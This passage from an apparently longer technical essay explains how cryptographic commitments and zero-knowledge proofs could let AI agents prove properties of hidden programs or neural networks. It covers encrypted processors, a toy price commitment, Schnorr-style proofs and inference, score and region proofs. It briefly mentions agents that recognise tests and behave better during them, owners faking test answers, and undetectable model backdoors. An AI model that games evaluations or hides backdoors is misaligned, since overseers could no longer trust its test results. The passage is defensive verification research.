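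The checker can search A's code as text or run it to see what it does. Running it requires an encrypted processor, which executes instructions without decrypting them. The closest working system is probably Phantom, which runs ordinary compiled programs while both the program and its input stay encrypted. Another encrypted processor, a 16-bit design from 2026, takes 6.4 milliseconds per clock cycle when the time is averaged over many programs, about 13 million times slower than a 2 GHz chip. B also can't see when an encrypted program has finished, so it must decide in advance how many steps to run.

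Neural networks are more manageable because they consist mostly of multiplications and additions, which some encryption schemes can do on thousands of numbers at once. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the times below for two language models, BERT-Base and the much larger Llama-3-8B, running on Nvidia graphics processors. For Llama, the times cover reading an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) but not writing a whole answer.

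| Network | Hardware | Earlier system | TurboFHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | one A100 | 602 s | 24.6 s |
| BERT-Base | eight H100s | – | 4.94 s |
| Llama-3-8B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 116 s | 85.3 s |
| Llama-3-8B | eight RTX PRO 6000s | 20 s | 21.6 s |

The earlier example of an agent that sometimes mistakes a test for the real game needed 34 tests. At 21.6 seconds per prompt, those would take about 12 minutes, and 340 tests would take about two hours. Llama-3-8B has eight billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models are thought to have.

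These times also make the protocol look faster than it would be, because these systems encrypt only the user's prompt, not the model's weights. In the protocol the weights are A's secret, so B would have to compute on encrypted weights. Multiplying two encrypted numbers requires a slow extra step that multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one does not. Memory would probably be a bigger obstacle. According to Jayashankar and colleagues, Llama-3-8B needs 112 terabytes even with unencrypted weights. They cut this by a factor of more than 100, but with a compression method designed for unencrypted weights.

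Existing systems are better suited to the reverse arrangement, in which B encrypts its test prompts and A runs its own model on them. A's owner could not prepare for the tests because it would not see them. But B would receive full answers to questions of its choice, which reveal much more than one bit per session, and A could run a different model.

Dedicated chips would help, though perhaps not enough. Jayashankar and colleagues found that ordinary graphics processors come within a factor of 4.4 of the best custom chip designs they compared. The Stack reports in *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* that Intel showed dedicated hardware in March 2026.

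Narrower checks can avoid general homomorphic computation. *Detecting Vulnerabilities in Encrypted Software Code while Ensuring Code Privacy* (2025) describes a system that turns a program's data and control flows into an encrypted index, which authorised people can search for security flaws. This suits an owner who wants to find flaws, but an agent trying to pass an inspection has a reason to submit a false index. B would therefore need proof that the index matches the code.

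The original protocol is practical today for a short, explicit rule. At a millisecond per gate, a checker with 10,000 gates would take about ten seconds. Signing the result under encryption would add many millions of gates and take hours, but choosing between two random strings instead would take less than a second.

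## Proving that a hidden rule has a property

One repair to the encrypted-code protocol was for agent A to run the checker on its own code and send B only a zero-knowledge proof of the result. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski worked out this approach in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (2023) for sellers, auctioneers and employers who want to commit to a rule without revealing it. They published a revised version in June 2026 as *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*.

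A *mechanism* is a rule that turns people's reports into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a winner and a price. Designers normally publish their mechanisms so that everyone can check the rule beforehand and the outcome afterwards. But publishing a mechanism can reveal secrets. A buyer who sees a seller's profit-maximising price, and knows what the seller believes about demand, can often work out the seller's costs. An intermediary entrusted with a secret can also leak it, as Böttiger did when Goethe left his price with him.

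Canetti and colleagues do without the third person. Their protocol has three messages:

1. The designer sends a cryptographic commitment to the rule and a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has some agreed property.
2. The players report their private information, such as their bids.
3. The designer announces the outcome and proves, again in zero knowledge, that the hidden rule produces this outcome from those reports.

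### A price hidden in four numbers

The simplest such rule is a price. A seller fixes a price, a buyer says what the item is worth to him, and he buys at the seller's price if it is no higher than that value. If the price is higher, he should learn only that it is higher.

The commitment uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. In a toy version with the prime 23, both sides know the public numbers g = 2 and h = 3. To commit to a bit, the seller picks a secret exponent and publishes g raised to that exponent if the bit is 0, or h raised to it if the bit is 1. With exponent 5, a 0 becomes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. With exponent 4, a 1 becomes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12. To open the commitment later, she reveals the bit and the exponent, and the buyer repeats the calculation.

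Nobody can learn the bit from the published number, even with unlimited computing power. As the exponent runs from 1 to 10, the powers of 2 and the powers of 3 give the same ten remainders in different orders. With a random exponent, 12 is therefore equally likely to stand for a 0 or a 1.

The guarantee that the seller can't change the bit is weaker, because it depends on her not knowing how 2 and 3 are related. Modulo 23, 3 equals 2⁸, since 256 divided by 23 leaves a remainder of 3. If she knew this, she could rewrite 3⁴ as 2³², which equals 2¹⁰ because the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. She could then open 12 as either a 1 with exponent 4 or a 0 with exponent 10.

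Anyone can find the 8 by trying exponents. Real systems therefore use a prime hundreds of digits long, because nobody knows a feasible way to find the exponent at that size. Finding it is called the *discrete logarithm* problem, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on its difficulty. The seller must not choose the two public numbers herself, because she could make one a power of the other and know the exponent. Canetti and colleagues assume that both numbers come from a random draw that neither side controls, and suggest sources such as the random numbers published by NIST, the American standards institute.

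The seller makes one commitment for each binary digit of the price, so four commitments cover prices from 0 to 15. A price of 11 is 1011 in binary, and the seller might commit to it as follows.

| Binary digit of the price | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret exponent | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Power | 3⁴ | 2⁵ | 3⁵ | 3⁹ |
| Published number | 12 | 9 | 13 | 18 |

If the buyer then says the item is worth 14 to him, the seller reveals the price and the four exponents. He checks them against the published numbers and pays 11. She can't charge him 14 instead, because 14 is 1110 in binary and she would have to open the second commitment as a 1 and the fourth as a 0.

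### Proving that the price is too high

Suppose instead that the item is worth 9 to the buyer. The seller has to prove that her price is at least 10, which is 1010 in binary. A four-digit number is at least 1010 exactly when two things are true:

- its first digit is 1;
- its second or third digit is 1.

The same method works for any threshold. Wherever the threshold has a 1, the price must have a 1 in the same place or in some earlier place where the threshold has a 0.

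A committed digit is 1 if the seller knows an exponent that turns 3 into the published number. For the first digit, she therefore has to show that she knows how to turn 3 into 12, without giving away the exponent. A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr does this:

1. The seller picks a random number, say 6, and sends 3⁶, which leaves 16.
2. The buyer sends a random challenge, say 3.
3. She multiplies the challenge by her secret exponent, 4, and adds her random number. The sum is 18. She subtracts 11, because the powers repeat every 11 steps, and sends 7.
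4. He checks that 3⁷ equals 16 × 12³. Both leave 2, so he accepts.

A seller who could answer two different challenges after the same first message could work out the exponent from her two answers. A seller who does not know the exponent can therefore prepare for at most one challenge. She passes one time in 11 in this example, and practically never with a huge prime. The buyer learns nothing beyond the fact that the seller knows the exponent, because he could have made up the exchange himself by choosing the challenge and the answer first and then calculating a first message to fit.

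The claim about the second or third digit is harder to prove, because the buyer must not find out which of the two is 1. Ronald Cramer, Ivan Damgård and Berry Schoenmakers solved this in 1994. The seller runs Schnorr's protocol for both digits at once, splitting the buyer's challenge between them as she likes, as long as the two shares add up to it. She can therefore fake the proof for one digit by choosing its share in advance and making up an exchange to fit, as the buyer could have done. The buyer's challenge then determines the other share, which the seller can answer only if she knows the exponent.

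In the toy example the second digit is 0 and the third is 1, so she fakes the second. The buyer's challenge is 9.

| | Second digit (published as 9) | Third digit (published as 13) |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 2, made up to fit | 3³, which leaves 4 |
| Share of the challenge | 7, fixed in advance | 9 − 7 = 2 |
| Answer | 10, fixed in advance | 3 + 2 × 5 = 13, less 11, so 2 |
| Buyer's check | 3¹⁰ and 2 × 9⁷ both leave 8 | 3² and 4 × 13² both leave 9 |

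Both columns pass, and nothing in them shows which one the seller faked. This is true even if the buyer chooses his challenge dishonestly.

The method extends to a second-price auction with a secret minimum price. If the minimum is above every bid, the seller proves this and keeps the item. If it lies between the two highest bids, she reveals it and the winner pays it. If it is no higher than the second-highest bid, she proves that and the winner pays the second-highest bid without learning the minimum.

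### Proving a property of the rule

A seller offering one item at one price has nothing to prove beforehand, because no buyer can lose by answering honestly. Under some other rules a buyer can, so those rules are not incentive compatible.

Canetti and colleagues use the example of a seller who charges s₁ for a 50% chance of getting an item, and a further s₂ to make it certain. The buyer states how much he values the item. Under the rule, he buys the 50% chance if half his value is at least s₁, and pays the further s₂ if half his value is also at least s₂.

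The rule is incentive compatible, meaning that the buyer does best by reporting his true value, exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. Suppose instead that s₁ is 6, s₂ is 3 and the buyer's value is 10. An honest buyer gets nothing, because half of 10 is below 6. If he claims a value of 12, he gets the item for 9 and gains 1. The seller therefore has to prove that s₁ ≤ s₂, although the buyer can't see either price.

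For every binary place, she proves that s₁ has a 0 there, s₂ has a 1 there, or s₁ has a 0 and s₂ a 1 at some earlier place. Each proof again shows that she knows at least one of several exponents, except that the last option requires her to know two at once. Canetti and colleagues extended the 1994 protocol to cover such combinations.

If the buyer takes both halves, he should learn what he owes, s₁ + s₂, but neither price separately. The seller commits to the digits she carries when adding the prices and proves that the digits in each column add up correctly. She could do the same for any computation by committing to every intermediate bit and proving that each follows from the ones before. This kind of proof therefore works for any rule that can be written in bits.

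In the general construction, the rule can be a whole program, such as a Python function, and the property can be a statement in a formal proof language like Lean. The designer writes a formal proof that her program has the property, then proves in zero knowledge that she has such a proof. The players see neither the program nor the formal proof.

Contracts can also stay hidden. An employer could offer a salesman a commission, prove that it is a fixed share of revenue after costs and large enough to be worth his effort, and keep both the share and the costs secret. If revenue is 1,000 and the commission is 90, the salesman can't tell whether he received 10% of the 900 left after costs of 100 or 15% of the 600 left after costs of 400.

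### Four requirements

The general result concerns a whole family of protocols, one for each choice of six limits. Four of them cap the rules that the protocol can handle: the length of the rule's description, the number of random bits it uses, its running time, and the length of the formal proof that it has the property. The other two concern attackers. B is the number of computing steps an attacker can run, and ε is the highest chance of success that the users will tolerate. Canetti and colleagues require each protocol to be:

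- *Implementing.* If the designer follows the instructions, all the checks pass and the outcome is the one that her rule prescribes.
- *Committing.* Whatever a cheating designer does within B steps, her first message settles on some rule that has the promised property. For any reports the players then make, the chance that all the checks pass but the outcome departs from that rule is at most ε.
- *Hiding.* Take any two rules that have the property. A program limited to B steps that studies the designer's first message can't tell them apart, except with an advantage of at most ε. The same is true after the outcome, provided that both rules would have produced it.
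- *Computationally unobtrusive.* Honest participants need little more computation than if the designer had published the rule. The extra cost may grow with B and 1/ε, but more slowly than any power of them.

The designer can meet the committing requirement without having written down a rule, or even understanding her own software. If the software passes the checks, it behaves as if she had chosen a rule at the start, and players can rely on that rule's property without knowing what the rule is.

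The theorem is that a family of protocols meeting all four requirements exists if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Any one of four assumptions is enough. One is that nobody can feasibly break RSA encryption, and another is that nobody can feasibly solve large systems of linear equations containing small random errors, a problem called learning with errors. The other two concern relatives of the discrete logarithm problem, one of them combined with a further problem about noisy equations. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but anyone who broke the protocol could use the same method to solve the problem behind it.

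In the price example, only the committing guarantee needs such an assumption. Experts expect large quantum computers to be able to solve the discrete logarithm problem. A seller with such a computer could open her commitments either way, but a buyer with one still couldn't read an old price, because the published numbers don't contain it. This is an advantage over sending an encrypted copy of the code. The general theorem is weaker, since its secrecy also holds only against attackers limited to B steps.

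The fourth requirement is weaker than its name suggests, because it permits a slowdown equal to the seventh power of the logarithm of B. If B is 2¹²⁸, a common security target, the slowdown can be 128⁷, or about 560 trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the general method is practical, and Canetti and colleagues describe the cryptographic building blocks they cite for it as a proof of concept. But they say the price and lottery examples would run on a smartwatch.

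### Hidden strategies for agents

The 2023 version also sketches a case where the secret is a player's strategy in a sequential game, in which players act in turn. At the start, the player commits cryptographically to its strategy and proves only selected properties of it, such as that its choices depend on the earlier course of the game only in specific ways. Each time the player acts, it proves that the action is consistent with the committed strategy. More than one player can do this.

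The sketch is a single paragraph without a theorem, and the 2026 version leaves it out for brevity. It applies only to players with "commitment power", meaning they would suffer severely if their public statements proved inconsistent. The proofs expose a broken commitment but do not prevent it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2, so the penalty for exposure must be greater than 2 to deter defection. Alternatively, the players could give no effect to a move without a valid proof, for example by having a smart contract hold the payments.

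The four-program game shows how this could work for agents. Write cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, so that a Reciprocator, which cooperates on "pass" and defects on "fail", is the pair 1, 0. With the exponents used above, it publishes 12 and 9. The agent must prove the property that its first entry is 1, which it can do with Schnorr's protocol for the number 12. If the opponent also passes, the agent opens the first entry and cooperates, and nobody finds out whether it would have punished a failure. If the opponent fails, the agent has to open the second entry, which makes its willingness to punish public.

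There is no inspector who could leak the program or sell a false pass. The proof also provides a kind of binding without certifying what software the agent runs, because each move comes with evidence that the committed program prescribes it, however the agent chose it. But the evidence covers only moves in the game, so an agent could keep its promise to cooperate and still tell a competitor what it had learned.

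The inequality proof can also help an agent that faces threats but doesn't know whether its rivals can reach its capitulation threshold. The agent could commit to the threshold and prove only that it exceeds some figure, such as the largest threat anyone has made so far. That would discourage threats up to that figure without revealing to a stronger rival how large a threat would make the agent give in. Like any such commitment, this works only if something makes the agent stick to the threshold when a threat arrives.

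### When both programs are hidden

A seller with a hidden price deals with buyers who have no hidden rule and only report their values. Early work on conditional commitments was similarly one-sided. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Nigel Howard's 1971 book let only one player at a time condition its action on the other's fixed action. If both players condition on each other, their conditions can conflict. For example, a Reciprocator's and a Contrarian's conditions would conflict if the inspector tried to pass exactly those programs that will cooperate.

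Two agents with hidden programs could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the exact wording of the property and on a source for the public random numbers.
2. Each publishes a commitment to its program.
3. Once both commitments are public, each publishes a proof that its program has the property.
4. Everyone checks both proofs. A valid proof counts as "pass" and anything else as "fail".
5. Each agent plays the entry for the other's result and proves that it has done so.

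The two-entry table keeps the statement in step 1 from referring to itself, as it did with an inspector, because a public rule outside both programs decides when the input is "pass". The natural wording, "cooperates with any program that has a valid proof of this property", refers to itself, so it would have to contain a description of its own checker. Since the proofs are public, neither agent has to prove that it checked the other's correctly.

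Both agents should also commit before either shows a proof, because committing first can be an advantage. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on the content of other players' commitments. In one example, the first player commits to a ruinous outcome for both players unless the second chooses an option in which the first gains 1 and the second loses 1, so the second player's best response is to give in. Hiding the programs would not prevent this, because an agent could prove in zero knowledge that its program will carry out the threat. An agent is harder to exploit if it fixes its own program before seeing any proofs and accepts only proofs of the agreed property.

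Copying is another problem that a lone seller doesn't have. Cryptographers call a commitment scheme *non-malleable* if nobody can turn someone else's commitment into a commitment to a related value. The definition in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) still allows a commitment to the same value.

The toy scheme fails this test. A rival who sees the numbers 12, 9, 13 and 18, which hide a price of 11, can square the first three to get 6, 12 and 8, then put a fresh commitment to 0 in front. Squaring doubles the secret exponents but leaves the bits unchanged, so he has committed to 0101, or 5, which is half the seller's price rounded down, without learning her price. When she opens her commitment, he will be able to open his. He can also get through Schnorr's protocol, as long as the seller responds, by squaring her first message, passing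 the challenge he receives on to her and doubling her answer.

An agent that copied a Reciprocator in this way would gain little, because it would still have to play as the Reciprocator does. In bargaining, though, a copying agent could tie its demands to a rival's secret terms. The general construction uses cryptographic tools designed to stay secure when many protocols run side by side, which should exclude disguised copies. Exact copies need a separate remedy, such as including the owner's name and a session number in the statement to be proved. The theorem covers one designer facing many players, and would need to be extended to cover two hidden programs that respond to each other.

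Even then, one weakness would remain, because an agent could wait for the other's proof and then withhold its own. It would learn that the other program has the property, but that is at most one bit of information, and the other agent would treat the missing proof as a failure.

### What a proof cannot cover

Canetti and colleagues say a main obstacle to applying zero-knowledge proofs is that people often can't specify exactly what they want to prove. They chose incentive compatibility and the condition that nobody loses by taking part, because economists agree on how to define both.

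Commitments between agents rarely have formal definitions. "Cooperates on 'pass'" is precise because the program has two inputs and two moves, but "negotiates in good faith" has no formal version that both sides would accept. A narrow substitute is easy to evade. For example, an agent could prove that it never charges more than the list price and then add a handling fee.

If a legal rule can be formalised, a firm could prove to a regulator that its auction obeys the rule without exposing trade secrets. Canetti and colleagues mention claims in an antitrust case that Google had adjusted the minimum prices in its auctions, and suggest that such proofs might make enforcement cheaper. They add that somebody may have to look at the mechanism directly if the regulator cares about the spirit of a law.

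The designer must also start with a proof that her rule has the property. Canetti and colleagues consider this a technicality, since a designer who knows that her rule has a property presumably has a proof of it. That is reasonable for an auction, but the developer of an agent built on a trained model usually relies on tests, which give her reason for confidence but can't be turned into a formal proof about every input.

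The outcome can reveal the rule even if the proof is perfect. In an example from the 2023 version, a designer chooses between projects and secretly gives some people's interests more weight than others'. She picks the project with the highest total weighted value. To make honesty worthwhile, she pays each person the project's total weighted value to everyone else, divided by that person's own weight.

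In a made-up example, two people have hidden weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the chosen project is worth 4 to the first and 3 to the second. The first receives (2/3 × 3) ÷ 1/3 = 6 and the second receives (1/3 × 4) ÷ 2/3 = 2. Adding each person's payment to the project's value gives 10 for the first and 5 for the second. These totals are always inversely proportional to the weights, so anyone who knows the reports and payments can deduce from this one outcome that the second person's weight is twice the first's. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because a trusted mediator who kept the weights secret but announced the same outcome would reveal just as much.

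A seller can randomize the payment so that the outcome reveals less about her hidden pricing rule. Instead of charging 17 for an item, she can charge 1,000 with a probability of 17 in 1,000 and otherwise nothing. The average payment is the same, but the buyer sees only whether he pays. He needs to know that the draw was fair, so both sides contribute a random number and the seller proves that she combined them correctly. This method suits agents that make many small purchases better than an agent that makes a single large one.

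The other option is to hide the reports as well, using secure multi-party computation. According to the 2023 version, this takes far more computation, a large enough group of participants could corrupt the result, and the extra messages give players new ways to threaten each other. The basic protocol avoids the last problem because players only send reports and don't need to reply to the designer's proofs.

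Finally, each side has to trust the software that makes or checks the proofs, because a faulty checker could accept a false proof and a faulty prover could leak the rule. Canetti and colleagues compare this with the lock symbol in a web browser, which people trust because a reputable company wrote the browser and independent experts have examined it. The company never sees the messages that the browser encrypts, and the author of the proof software would likewise never receive the hidden rule. Each side relies only on its own copy, so a sound checker protects the buyer whatever software the seller uses, and a sound prover keeps the seller's rule secret whatever software the buyer uses.

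## Zero-knowledge proofs about neural networks

The rules in Canetti and colleagues' worked examples consist of one or two prices. But an agent in real use probably runs on a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) argues that trusted third parties are rarely practical for auditing such models, because they need scarce expertise and access to trade secrets, and because developers and users often have no third party that both trust.

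An owner who has published a cryptographic commitment to the weights can instead try to prove something about them in zero knowledge:

- An *inference proof* shows that the committed network produced a particular output from a particular input.
- A *score proof* shows that the committed network reaches a certain score on a particular set of test cases.
- A *region proof* shows that the committed network behaves in a certain way on every input in some region, including inputs that nobody has tried.

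A conditional commitment is a promise about inputs that haven't arrived yet, so it needs a region proof. Region proofs are also the hardest to produce. Inference proofs now work for small language models, while region proofs have so far worked only for networks with a few million weights.

### Turning a network into arithmetic

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

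Proof systems need the computation as an *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed list of additions and multiplications. They work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so fractions are the first obstacle. The usual solution is quantization, which *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes as multiplying each number by a scaling factor and rounding the result. With a factor of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an input of 1.25 becomes 125. Their product, 4,625, is scaled by 10,000, so the prover has to divide it by 100 to return to a scale of 100. A circuit can't round, so the prover supplies the quotient, 46, and the remainder, 25, then proves that 100 × 46 + 25 = 4,625 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99.

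The result represents 0.46, although the exact answer is 0.4625. The proof therefore applies to a rounded copy of the network, which can occasionally give a different answer from the original. An owner can avoid the mismatch by also running the rounded copy in the game.

ReLU is the other obstacle, because "negative" has no direct meaning in arithmetic modulo a prime. The prover could split each number into binary digits, as the seller did with her price. Many recent systems use a *lookup* instead. The two sides agree on a public table that lists every possible input to the function with its output, and the prover shows that each of her hidden input-output pairs appears in the table, without revealing where.

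Proving the matrix multiplications takes less computation than their number suggests. One can check a claimed product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector, which takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong product almost never passes. The non-linear steps don't have this structure, and *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) attributes the high overhead of proofs to them. Larger models also take more work to prove, because the prover has to account for every weight and for the intermediate results of every layer. A researcher's note, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), puts the usual overhead at more than a thousand times the computation needed to run the model.

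### Proving where an output came from

In an inference proof, the commitment, the input and the output are public, and the weights are private. The prover shows that her weights match the commitment and that running them on the input gives the output.

Most of the progress has been on GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. According to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, proving one token (a word or part of a word) of GPT-2's output took 3,600 seconds three years ago and takes 1.5 seconds now. Two other systems from 2026 have even lower reported times. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens of an answer, and *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole transcript of an agent's work in one pass.

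| System | Model | Proving time per token | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.34 s | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2, 512-token transcript | 0.40 s | 0.42 s |

When an agent in the agent system calls a tool, the proof also includes evidence that the tool returned the result the agent received, so the owner can't invent a result. Proving a real run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.28 seconds.

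Proofs for larger models take longer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. One 183 kB proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. Gailly and colleagues point out that zkLLM covers only parts of the computation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites an unreviewed figure of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a newer model with eight billion weights. It also notes that in August 2026 a start-up announced proofs for a model with 31 billion weights without publishing the proving time or memory required.

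More hardware speeds up proving if the work divides well. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the computation so that separate machines can prove separate layers, and each layer's proof is about 6.9 kB. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues report in *zkComposer* (2026) that adding threads to a single machine helps much less, and they still call the overhead of existing systems prohibitive.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a protocol that needs less computation, but it would not suit a network whose weights must stay secret. The protocol records the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals values only along a path through the network. The proof has to include the weights on that path, so every check reveals some of them.

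Inference proofs provide binding. If an inspector has approved the network behind a commitment, the proof shows that the same network wrote the reply. The proof must also cover the agent's instructions, because an owner can change the agent's behaviour by changing them. The owner can commit to the instructions without revealing them. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so an owner could generate fifty replies and prove the one she likes best. To prevent this, both sides should contribute to the random numbers, as in the randomized payments described earlier.

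### Proving a test score

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the standard design for a score proof. The test cases, the correct answers and the pass mark are public. Inside the proof, the prover checks her weights against the commitment, runs the network on every test case, computes the score and compares it with the pass mark.

Proving a test result takes roughly as much computation as proving one inference per test case. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model answers each in 500 tokens. At the rate Gailly and colleagues report for Gemma 3, the proof would take about four days. At their highest rate, 1,855 tokens a minute with the work spread over several machines, it would take four and a half hours.

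*PrivaDE* (2025) uses sampling to reduce how much computation the owner must prove. The owner first commits to the weights and the intermediate results. The verifier then picks some test cases at random and a few layers of the network for each, and the owner proves only those layers. In a hypothetical example, an owner fakes 50 of 1,000 answers, hiding each fake in a single layer of a 32-layer network. If the verifier picks 100 answers and four layers of each, the owner has to prove just over 1% of the computation, but the verifier has only about a 47% chance of catching the fraud. If the verifier checks all 32 layers of the same 100 answers, the owner has to prove 10% of the computation, and the chance of catching the fraud rises above 99%.

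The verifier should choose the test cases after the owner commits to the weights, because an owner who knows them beforehand can train the network on them. The warhead inspector likewise chooses which detectors go where after the host has preloaded them. Even then, the proof shows only that the committed network achieved the score. If the agent recognises tests and behaves better in them, the score will reflect that better behaviour.

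### Proving behaviour on every input in a region

Reading a model's weights cannot reliably replace a region proof. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can hide flaws in some models that no feasible examination would find, even with full access to the weights.

Exact verification of a network is possible in principle. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But a network with 40 ReLUs can have about a trillion patterns, and the number doubles with each ReLU added. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. FairProof, an early system from 2024, listed all the patterns and could handle only about 100 weights.

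Larger networks need approximate methods. CROWN, the one that Zhong and colleagues use, encloses each non-linear function between two straight lines and carries the resulting bounds through the network. The following toy network, invented for illustration, has one input x and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The output is 0 when x is negative, rises to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays there. It never exceeds 1. Let the region be all x between −1 and 2:

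1. In this region the first ReLU lies below the line 2(x + 1)/3, which joins its values at the two ends.
2. The second ReLU is never below 0.
3. The output is therefore at most 2(x + 1)/3, which reaches 2 when x = 2.

This proves that the output never exceeds 2, but not that it never exceeds 1, which is also true. Splitting the region at 0.5 makes the lower limit provable. In the left half, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.5. In the right half, the first ReLU is exactly x and the second is at least x − 1, so the output is at most 1.

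Splitting works well with one input but badly with many. Halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit would give about 10²³⁶ pieces. Approximate methods therefore tend to cover small regions, such as all images that differ from a given image by no more than a small amount at any pixel. CROWN can fail to certify a true claim, so a failure to certify does not show that the claim is false.

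Zhong and colleagues built PANDA, which proves in zero knowledge that a CROWN calculation is correct. The model's owner and the verifier agree on the central input, the size of the region around it and the claim to be proved. The owner runs CROWN as usual, commits to the weights and all the resulting bounds, and proves that each bound follows from earlier ones.

Much of the saving comes from proving only that the owner's lines are valid, and leaving out the search that found them. For an upper line over a ReLU, it is enough to check the two ends of the interval, because a ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its values there. For a smooth S-shaped function such as tanh, the gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the curve has the same slope as the line. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with any given slope, so four checks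 are enough to cover every input in the interval.

The table gives PANDA's results on one processor core.

| Network | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical queries, 2 layers of 128 neurons | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 3 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Handwritten digits, 4 layers of 1,024, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

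The four-layer networks have 2.9 million weights, over 10,000 times as many as FairProof could handle. CROWN alone takes less than half a second on them, so for the ReLU network, generating the proof takes around 500 times as long as the calculation it certifies.

Each PANDA proof covers only the region around a single input, so a second image needs a second proof. The prototype leaves out the step that hides the weights, which Zhong and colleagues expect to add only a small constant factor to the proving time. They tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already certified, and it confirmed all of them. They have no general proof that rounding can't make PANDA accept a false claim. The network's architecture is public, although an owner could disguise it with dummy layers.

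*FairZK* (2025) describes a way to prove a whole network's fairness score, calculated from its weights, with about as much computation as proving one inference. Zhong and colleagues say that this approach gives weaker bounds. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) runs CROWN as a secure two-party computation, which keeps both the weights and the other side's input secret. This takes 0.1 to 200 seconds, depending on the model and the connection. But its guarantees hold only if both sides follow the protocol, and an agent that wants an undeserved pass has an incentive to break it.

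### Proving that a formal proof exists

PANDA proves in zero knowledge only that the owner has a valid set of bounds. The search for those bounds happens outside the proof. Canetti and colleagues' general construction handles formal proofs about programs the same way, and other researchers have built working systems that do so.

Many questions about program safety reduce to showing that a logical formula has no solution, as Luick, Kolesar and colleagues, in *ZKSMT*, explain. Take a program with the rule "if the offer is above the floor, accept". Let A stand for "the offer is above the floor" and B for "the program accepts". The rule says "not A, or B". A violation would need A to be true and B to be false. The formula combines all three statements, and two steps show that they conflict:

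1. "Not A, or B" together with A gives B.
2. B together with "not B" gives a contradiction.

No violation is possible. Real proofs have the same form but can be millions of steps long. A system called ZKUNSAT hides each intermediate statement behind a cryptographic commitment and proves that each step is valid. The verifier learns only the number of steps and the length of the longest statement.

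Memory has been the main limit. Modern solvers write proofs in chains that combine many statements at once, but ZKUNSAT broke each chain into two-statement steps and stored every result. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) checks the chains directly, after padding or cutting them to the same length so that their lengths reveal nothing. With 32 GB of memory, ZKUNSAT handled 220 of 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition and ran out of memory on the rest. The new method, using chains of length 16, handled about 62% more proofs than ZKUNSAT.

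ZKUNSAT hides the proof but not the formula, which describes the program. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) hides the program too. The owner commits to the program and publishes the property along with a *ranking function*, which gives every program state a non-negative whole number. One of the paper's test programs sends a connection request and waits for a reply, retrying at most three times, and the property is that it never waits forever. A suitable ranking function might count the waiting time left across the remaining attempts. The owner proves that every step of waiting in the hidden program lowers this number and that no step raises it. The number can't fall forever, so the waiting must end.

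The faster method works for programs made of simple rules, in which each condition and update is a linear formula on whole numbers. Proving the property of the connection program took about a minute and checking the proof took 10 seconds, whether the program had 32 states or 32,768. Proofs for larger tasks, based on the protocol that assigns internet addresses, took 15 to 21 minutes to produce and about two minutes to check.

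Berrang and colleagues warn that the published property or ranking function can itself reveal the program. If a bargaining agent published a ranking function that counted the remaining rounds, the other side would learn exactly how long the agent was prepared to hold out.

### A promise by a language model

Suppose that an agent sells an item for its owner and promises to accept any offer at or above its committed floor, which is 600. If the agent is a large language model with the floor written into its instructions, its owner could prove a good deal:

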